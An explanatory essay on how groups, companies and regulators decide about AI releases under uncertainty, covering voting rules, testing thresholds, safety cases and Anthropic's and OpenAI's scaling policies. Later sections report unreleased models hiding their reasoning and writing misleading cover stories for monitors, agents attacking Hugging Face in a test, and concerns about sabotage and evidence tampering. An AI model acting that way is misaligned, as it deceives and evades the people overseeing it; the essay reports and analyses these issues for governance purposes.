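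Discussion before a vote seems to matter more than the choice of voting rule. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. The rules led to quite different outcomes when people could not talk before voting, but discussion shrank the differences considerably and improved decisions under every rule. Reviewers of an AI system should therefore share their warnings before they vote, which is easy within one company but harder among rivals.

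### When a group decides how long to test

A group that shares all its evidence must still agree when to stop collecting it. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) extends Wald's sequential test to committees. At each moment, every member can vote for one of two options or wait for more evidence, and the process ends when enough members vote for the same option.

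Under majority rule, one very impatient member can rush the whole committee. Suppose one member of a three-person committee leans towards release, another leans towards holding back, and the third just wants the matter settled. The cautious member would like more tests, but if the next few results are good, the impatient member may join the one who favours release and end the discussion. The cautious member therefore has a reason to vote against release now, while the impatient member might still agree. The member who favours release likewise has a reason to vote for it now, because bad results could lead the impatient member to side with the cautious one. In an earlier working paper, *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, Chan and Suen (2012) show that deliberation can almost completely collapse in this way.

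A supermajority rule prevents the collapse because one impatient member can no longer complete a winning coalition. Chan and Suen also find that one extremely patient member can make the committee deliberate forever only if the rule requires unanimity. A developer or regulator worried about both haste and deadlock might therefore prefer a rule like four out of five. For a balanced committee, another solution is to let a moderate chair decide when to stop. Chan and colleagues find that all members of such a committee would prefer this to requiring unanimity.

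*Sequential Deliberation* (Lizzeri and Yariv, 2010) argues that voting rules may matter little when more evidence is easy to get. Group members who disagree about the decision can still agree that gathering more evidence is worthwhile, and they continue until it is strong enough to convince them all. The paper cites a study of 326 criminal cases in Birmingham, England, soon after a reform allowed majority verdicts, in which juries reached only 15 verdicts by majority.

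All these models assume that evidence keeps arriving and eventually becomes strong enough to convince anyone. That is why Chan and colleagues find that stricter voting rules lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. In the running example, the evidence levels off at the risk floor, and more testing cannot convince a party with a loss ratio of 100. Past that point, a stricter rule prolongs testing without making the decision more accurate.

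*Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2022) tested some of these ideas in a laboratory. Participants watched a noisy signal that gradually revealed which of two equally likely states was true. They earned $2 for a correct guess and paid 40 cents per minute of watching. Their screens displayed the current probability of each state, so nobody had to calculate it. The best policy was to stop when the probability of either state reached 81%, however long that took.

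People deciding alone stopped watching at 77% certainty on average, which is close to the best policy, but they settled for less the longer they watched. Groups of three that decided by majority were faster and less accurate. When the decision had to be unanimous, members behaved almost exactly as they would have alone, so the most demanding member determined when the group stopped. Unanimous groups that could stop at any time earned the most after subtracting the cost of watching.

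The same drop in standards could happen during a long safety review. A board that would have rejected a 5% risk in March may accept it in September because its members are tired of waiting, which is another reason to write down the loss ratio in advance. The finding that unanimity worked well is harder to apply to AI. All participants in the experiment had the same incentives and saw the same probability, so they had much less to disagree about than rival companies or governments do.

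### When the developer supplies the evidence

The party that wants approval usually pays for the tests and decides when to stop them. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model a developer that gains from approval whether or not its product is good, and an approver that gains only if the product is good. In their model, all results are public, and the outcome depends on how much control the approver has over testing.

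If the developer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it tests only until the approver is just willing to agree. In the running example, a developer facing an approver with a loss ratio of 20 would stop after 13 clean series, when the risk is barely below the approver's threshold, so approving leaves the approver hardly better off than refusing.

If the approver can send the developer back for more tests, it will demand more evidence than its own threshold requires, because it does not pay for the tests. The developer anticipates this and gives up sooner when early results are disappointing, so some good products never reach the market. Both sides end up better off if the approver commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard, which gives the developer more reason to keep testing.

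Henry and Ottaviani compare these arrangements to stages in the history of American drug regulation. Early in the twentieth century, companies could market a drug whenever they liked. In 1938, after about 106 people died from a medicine containing a toxic solvent, Congress required companies to submit safety data before marketing a drug. The regulator gradually gained the power to ask for more. Amendments in 1962, prompted by the birth defects that thalidomide had caused abroad, let the regulator set standards before research began. Frontier AI companies in the United States, which normally decide for themselves when to release a model, are closest to the earliest stage.

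In the model, a stronger approver is better for society only if testing is cheap and delay does little harm. In that case, commitment by the approver eliminates both kinds of error, while letting the developer decide leads to too many false clearances. If testing is expensive enough, letting the developer decide is better, because a strict approver ignores the developer's costs and gains and discourages useful research.

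However, Henry and Ottaviani measure the benefit to society by adding the developer's payoff to the approver's. A catastrophic AI failure would harm many other people. Unless the approver's losses already include that harm, or the harm is small, their result does not support letting AI developers decide.

The assumption that all results are public matters just as much. Suppose a developer runs two test series for every one it reports and discards a failed series whenever the other is clean. A system with a detectable fault fails any one series 20% of the time, so it fails both only 4% of the time. The reported clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.96, compared with 0.8 for one clean series and 0.64 for two when every result is reported. An approver that knows what the developer is doing can correct for it, but one that doesn't will be far too confident. Registering tests before running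 them, as drug companies do with clinical trials, would prevent this. Outsiders also need to see the results, and they often can't. For example, Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence from an assessment by the evaluation group METR, as the next section describes.

### Why the same evidence may not convince everyone

Publishing all the evidence does not guarantee agreement. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that seems to imply otherwise. If rational people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are *common knowledge* (everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on), they cannot disagree. Learning that another person disagrees would itself be evidence, and each would keep adjusting until their probabilities matched.

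The requirement that everyone start with the same probabilities is the hardest to meet. Chan and Suen show that some differences in starting beliefs have the same effect as differences in values. For example, a party that starts with twice the odds that a system is unsafe behaves just like a party with the original odds and twice the loss ratio. It needs stronger evidence, but will agree if that evidence arrives.

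This equivalence holds only if everyone agrees on what each test result means. Parties that start with the same overall probability may still disagree about how much of it comes from faults that tests cannot reveal. Clean results then make their estimates diverge, as in the earlier example with a range of probabilities, and one party may become willing to proceed while another with the same loss ratio never does.

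The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute project that tested whether people who disagree about AI can persuade each other. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 22 people for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work jointly on the question that divides them. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were all specialists in relevant subjects. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, and two specialists.

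Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their task was to understand why they disagreed and to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, preferably by 2030.

| Median estimate | Concerned group | Sceptics |
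|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The researchers counted both human extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as existential catastrophes. Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the project's arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

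Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the gap was not due to simple misunderstanding. It also did not depend mainly on what would happen in the next few years. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

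The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Different starting points lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

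To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 200. A problem found by the strongest red-team campaign described earlier has a ratio of 9. The sceptic would therefore need two or three independent findings of this strength, and sceptics would have to agree that the findings bore on the risk of an existential catastrophe.

These estimates date from the spring of 2023, and both groups may have changed their views since. The project was also small and deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly. But its main finding, that weeks of honest effort changed few minds, fits experience elsewhere. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported some change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave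 up their original theory, though many came to understand better when it applied.

People can agree on a decision without agreeing on a probability. If we treat the final estimates as the chance that some proposed step would end in catastrophe, the median concerned participant would hold back at any loss ratio above 4, and the median sceptic at any ratio above about 830. They would disagree at ratios between these, but many people would put the ratio for human extinction above 830, where both would hold back. One participant thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance.

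### Legible and illegible problems

Agreement can also be dangerous if it covers only the problems that everyone can see. In 2025 Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, divided safety problems into *legible* ones, which decision-makers can recognise and understand, and *illegible* ones, which they can't. A chatbot that explains how to build a bomb is a legible problem. An illegible one might be a system that gives excellent advice wherever people can check it, but subtly bad advice on moral questions where they can't.

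Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem remains unsolved. Solving that problem therefore brings the release closer and leaves less time to work on illegible problems, which leaders do not know to wait for. Work on highly legible problems could then have little value or even do harm. Dai thinks the most useful work is making illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them.

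Whether fixing a legible fault reduces risk depends on how likely leaders are to release the system without the fix. Suppose a system has a legible fault that would cause a catastrophe with probability 30% and an illegible one that would independently do so with probability 20%. Released with both, it has a 44% chance of causing a catastrophe. If researchers fix the legible fault, leaders release the system and the risk is 20%. If nobody fixes it and leaders hold the system back, the risk is zero for now. Fixing the legible fault reduces the risk if the probability that leaders would release the system without the fix is above about 45%.

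Many readers doubted that leaders would hold back, suggesting that competition, money and a high tolerance for risk would lead companies to proceed despite problems they fully understood. One pointed out that in July 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. That failure was embarrassing rather than catastrophic, but it shows that a highly visible problem may not stop a sale.

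Another reader worried more about fixes that make illegible problems worse than about false reassurance. For example, developers often train models on human ratings of their answers. This removes many obviously bad answers, but may also teach a model to produce answers that merely look good to raters.

Dai discusses a counterargument that he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as controlling today's models, before they can make progress on a less legible one, such as controlling models much more capable than people. If so, working on the legible problem also helps them solve the less legible one. In addition, if nobody uses the delay in Dai's argument to work on the illegible fault, leaving the legible one unsolved merely postpones the same risk.

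The argument is strongest as advice to decision-makers. A board that waits only until its list of known problems is empty in effect assumes that the probability of an undetectable fault is zero, which in the running example would be like treating the 3.6% floor as 0%. Even a board that can't name any illegible problems can ask how many important faults in earlier models were missing from everyone's list.

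### Common knowledge and the smoke-filled room

Sometimes people all notice a danger and still fail to act, because nobody knows that the others have noticed it too. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires, then pumped smoke into the room through a vent. When students were alone, 75% left to report the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two assistants who had secretly been told to ignore it.

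Latané and Darley also tested groups of three ordinary students. If group members had acted independently and reported the smoke as often as students who were alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups, but someone did in only 38%. The students apparently looked at one another for clues while trying to appear calm themselves, and each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

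This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which action becomes more likely as more people are able to act alone. Any student in the room could have acted alone, but adding people made action less likely because the students' judgements were no longer independent. An AI company could have the same problem if many employees privately doubted that a model was safe and each took the others' silence as confidence. The silence of ten colleagues who are watching each other is much weaker evidence than ten separate judgements.

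In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, used the experiment to explain what fire alarms do. People who see smoke already know there may be a fire. An alarm makes this common knowledge, so they can leave without fear of looking foolish. Yudkowsky argued that there would be no comparable signal that artificial general intelligence was near, and that people who waited for one would wait until it was too late.

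The experiment gives good reason to think that people can underreact together to ambiguous signs, but it does not show that an alarm for AI is impossible. Companies and governments could create one by agreeing beforehand that a particular test result will trigger a pause. Everyone would then know what the result meant and that the others knew it too. However, such an alarm would cover only dangers that people know how to test for.

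An easier measure is to collect opinions before people can see how others react. A company could ask everyone who worked on a model to estimate anonymously the probability that it is unsafe, then show the results to the whole group. If most of them put the figure at 10%, nobody could still mistake their colleagues' silence for confidence. They might still disagree about what to do, but they would be discussing their actual doubts.

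### Consensus as a condition for lifting a ban

Some proposals explicitly require broad agreement before development goes ahead. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

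Requiring a broad consensus rather than unanimity would prevent a few people whom no evidence could satisfy from keeping the ban in place forever. But someone would have to decide how broad the consensus must be. Suppose the ban would end once 90% of qualified scientists put the risk of catastrophe below 1%. It would then end when the scientist at the 90th percentile of worry was satisfied, and the views of everyone more worried would not matter. Changing either number could move the end of the ban by years.

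The choice of scientists could matter even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned group were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters. The researchers had selected the groups for their disagreement, so neither is a representative sample, but an official panel could still reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it admitted generalists. A poll of specialists, like a vote among developers, could also be too optimistic because the most worried people may have left the field.

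A poll can also produce false agreement. *When Consensus Acquits*, a study of collective verdicts, shows that honest and captured panels of judges are hardest to tell apart when they are unanimous. It discusses the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, which by tradition acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

The same logic applies to approving an AI system. Suppose a system is safe and 20 honest reviewers judge it separately, each with an 80% chance of approving it. All 20 would approve it only about 1% of the time. Suppose also that there was a 10% chance before the vote that the developer had captured the panel and would get 20 approvals regardless. A unanimous vote would then raise the probability of capture to 91%. A vote of 17 to 3 would be more reassuring, because a fully captured panel would not produce it. Unanimity would be less suspicious if the reviewers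 had discussed the same strong evidence before voting, so outsiders would need to know how the reviewers reached their views as well as how they voted.

A government could measure public support with polls, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and these might give different answers. One country's approval would not amount to approval by people elsewhere who would share the risk. People also rely on experts and companies to tell them about problems, so they could sincerely support a launch whose most serious problem they could not understand.

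The drafters of a ban could settle much of this in advance by specifying who will be asked, exactly what they will be asked, what share must agree, and how to check that the answers are independent. They would also need to say whether scientists are judging a particular system or superintelligence in general, since confidence in one design may not extend to the next.

The available evidence might never satisfy even a well-defined condition, and the ban would then be permanent. Some signatories might accept that outcome because they think the loss from a catastrophe would far outweigh anything superintelligence could offer. Others may have supported the ban only because they expected the evidence to arrive eventually, and they would have to decide what to do if it didn't.

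## What companies and governments have done while doubt remained

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published policies that describe in advance when a model would need stronger safeguards or a pause. Governments have mostly encouraged companies to set these limits themselves. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, for example, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks, if not reduced, would be intolerable. Such policies matter most when the evidence is unclear and the company would like to proceed. In those cases, companies have sometimes followed their written thresholds, but they have also revised them or relied on judgement instead.

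### Thresholds on risk and on capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit that companies can use to decide whether to go ahead. A *risk threshold* sets how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. A *capability threshold* is something a model can do, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon, that calls for stronger safeguards. Some laws also set thresholds for the computation used in training, but Koessler and colleagues would use these only to pick out models that need a closer look.

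Regulators in other industries often set risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A risk threshold addresses what people care about, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from an AI model. Capabilities are easier to test, so Koessler and colleagues advised companies to define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

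For example, suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a one in a million chance of success, so the yearly chance of an attack is about 1 in 10,000. A regulator decides that no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to that. If all 100 people used the model, doubling their chance of success would reach the limit, so doubling is the capability threshold. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten of them from getting help, the model could multiply the others' chance of success by up to 11 without exceeding the limit. These figures are invented, but if a company published such a calculation, critics could dispute each number.

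Koessler and colleagues also argue that a risk threshold makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. They conclude that thresholds should inform decisions without settling them, at least until risk estimates improve, and that regulators have more right than companies to set the thresholds.

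Companies have since adopted the last part of this advice more readily than the first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use capability thresholds. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised safeguards that would reduce risk to "acceptable levels" but gave no number. Its current policy, in force since July 2026, requires the company to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but also sets no numerical limit. Outsiders can therefore see Anthropic's capability thresholds, but not the level of risk those thresholds were meant to prevent.

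### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep using its ordinary safeguards only if it showed that a model was unlikely to reach any dangerous capability threshold. It had to identify the most likely routes to harm, test the model without its safety training, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out its abilities, and forecast how much more capable it might become with further training. If Anthropic could not show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3.

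Anthropic first applied this rule to a released model in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards against misuse for weapons and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards, but had prepared them early because it expected that one of its next models might need them.

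Anthropic's policy did not allow it to release Opus 4 with the old safeguards while it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. But the company could still release the model because the new safeguards were ready. The case is good evidence that a company will accept extra work and some inconvenience to users when it can't rule out a danger, but much weaker evidence about whether it would shelve a finished model if its policy required that.

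Anthropic also relaxed the safeguards that the threshold required that month. Under a revision that took effect on 14 May, the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle model weights. Previously it had excluded only a narrower group, highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. The argument is plausible, but a company that relaxes a standard in the same month that it first applies it will find it harder to convince outsiders that its analysis came before the decision.

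### When ruling out a threshold became a matter of judgement

A second threshold in the 2025 policy was the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company would have to apply the stricter security and present a case that it had reduced the risks from models with harmful goals to acceptable levels.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Under a strict reading of the 2025 rule, a company that can't confidently show that its model falls short should treat the threshold as passed. Anthropic instead judged that the model fell short, and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every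 new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

The report covered much of what the threshold would have required, so the practical difference may have been small. But the decision was based on judgement instead of the threshold, and two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy.

### The changing rule on pausing

Anthropic's 2025 policy required a pause if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place. The company would stop training any model of equal or greater capability until it was. If even temporary measures failed to control the risk, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, though it expected this would rarely be necessary.

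Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is the reasoning behind the race model described earlier. Anthropic now makes these commitments about delay:

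| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until Anthropic's own safeguards are at least as good |
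| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when competitors are close behind and their safeguards are weak or unknown, which is when a race is most dangerous. Under the 2025 policy, doubt about Anthropic's own model led to stricter safeguards, whereas under the current policy, doubt about other companies' models can release Anthropic from a commitment to delay. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

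*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of personal views published with the new version of Anthropic's policy, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some readers. It pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the old rule was unbreakable. Still, a company that breaks a definite rule has to explain itself, and it has much less to explain if the rule is conditional.

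In April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. The current text says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no commitment requires it. Whether to pause therefore now depends mainly on the company's judgement.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's current policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company reaches it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will accelerate further.

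The company concedes in its changelog that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April 2026 it clarified that it meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in an August risk report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

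The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 11 days of ordinary progress per year, which is far too small to matter in itself. No available measurement could reliably show whether the company was above or below the threshold.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.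 Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research.

Companies have good reason to take expected acceleration into account. A model's test scores reflect how fast research was moving when the company built it, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act after the acceleration has begun. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

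METR examined some of the evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including, Zinner reports, forecasts for future models. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the public can't evaluate METR's conclusion without that evidence.

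Meeting the threshold has milder consequences than it would have a year earlier. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI development. Before training or deploying a model that reached it, Anthropic would have needed at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model, and probably more. The current policy recommends roughly that level of security for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. Its plans include ambitious security research, thorough tests of its models' behaviour, and records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of misconduct by people or other AI systems.

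Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding. It is unclear whether any existing model now counts as "highly capable", the label that triggers the company's strongest commitments on delay and can require outside review of its risk reports. The policy applies that label to a model that crosses the threshold, but the November finding was largely about models that do not exist yet. So after two changes to its definition, the threshold provided a warning but did not determine what the company had to do next.

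### OpenAI, Google and the European code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, with the biological safeguards for a "High" model. The company said that this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. As with Opus 4, the release went ahead with added safeguards while the doubt remained.

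The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is stricter than Anthropic's current approach in one respect, because the safeguards stay in place until OpenAI announces a decision to change them.

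Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. A September 2025 revision extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each company that signs defines its own *acceptance criteria* for risk, since the code sets no common limit. These criteria must include measurable tiers based on capabilities and may also use estimates of risk. The company must also add a *safety margin* to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that work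 less well than expected. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must take appropriate action, such as restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

A safety margin would help in a case like the factor of 1.97. If a company had decided beforehand to treat anything above 1.8 as a doubling, it would not have needed to settle a dispute about a few hundredths. But too large a margin can make it impossible to proceed. In the running example, a developer with an action threshold of 4.8% can proceed after 13 clean series. If it lowers the threshold to 4% to allow for errors, it needs 18. If it lowers the threshold to 3.5%, below the risk floor of 3.6%, no number of clean series will be enough.

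Choosing the size of a safety margin is also difficult in practice. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used a buffer meant to ensure that the company could scale up training by about a factor of six before a model reached a dangerous level. A review a year later found that the company had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. Anthropic then dropped the requirement because it thought the science of testing was not mature enough to set a precise figure. The European code brings back the idea but lets each company decide how large its margin should be.

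### How a safety case leads to a decision

A safety case begins with a claim about a particular step, for instance that using a model inside the company will not lead to catastrophic sabotage. The case divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Reviewers look for gaps, and the decision-maker then compares the remaining risk with whatever limit applies. A good case also lists its assumptions, so the company knows what to monitor and when to reconsider its approval.

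Anthropic's Risk Reports serve much the same purpose. The company's experts draft a report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what to do about the model. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So in most cases, the people who approve the safety argument run the company or work for it. Anthropic says that outside bodies should ideally determine which arguments are good enough, because companies may disagree about what counts as good evidence.

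At first, a company can argue that a model is safe because it cannot carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. Once a model can do this, the company has to show that it would catch or block sabotage, or that the model has no tendency to attempt it. Anthropic's policy adds that AI systems may eventually produce much of the research behind a safety case, and that reviewers would then have to consider whether those systems had tampered with the evidence.

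METR tested one of these arguments in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

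METR therefore supported the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. An argument based on models' limited capabilities no longer holds once models improve enough. Three weeks after the review, Anthropic announced that it expected progress to double. The faster its models gain new abilities, the sooner it will need the evidence about safeguards and alignment that METR found lacking.

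The review came too late to affect the decisions it examined, because Anthropic was already using the models. In its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and says it will work towards having reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. Until that happens, an outside review can influence only later decisions.

### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

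More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies spoke to Mills for her November 2026 report, published by the news site Axios. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

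The accounts come from anonymous sources, and the article gives no test results showing how common the behaviour is. But so many people are unlikely to have invented the same dispute, and neither company denied it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

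In Mills's account, neither reply mentioned a threshold that the models had crossed. The companies appear to be deciding case by case, and several employees said they feared executives would put profit first. A written rule is supposed to reassure such employees, because they can check whether their employer follows it.

Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. Outsiders could therefore learn about a dangerous model that the company never releases. However, the 30 days begin only when Anthropic itself decides that the risks are significantly greater.

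### Amodei's plan to slow down

Two months before the Axios report, Amodei had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to drastically speed up AI research over the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He thought a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

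He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the company's October filing to mean that Anthropic would not go further unless the rest of the industry did too.

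A month later, the company went somewhat further. Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had also paused model launches and was prepared to extend the training delay. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones.

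No published threshold required the delay. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He does not specify the standard or say how the company will know when it has met it. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would convince it.

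Readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training a set of models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if such a public announcement were false, an employee would probably expose it. The evaluators now working inside the company may be able to settle such questions, if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

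The AI Futures Project tried to estimate how much time these measures would gain. Lifland reports that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A six-week delay gains so little because the company's other research continues. Waiting periods would have a larger effect if companies kept to them as AI took over more of the research:

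| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty. They measure only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed, whereas Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training. If the six weeks prevent the theft of the next model, they will be worth far more than three days. If they just give alignment research a little more time, they would remove only about 2% of the risk that safety work can remove, assuming the 20% yearly rate of safety progress used in an earlier example.

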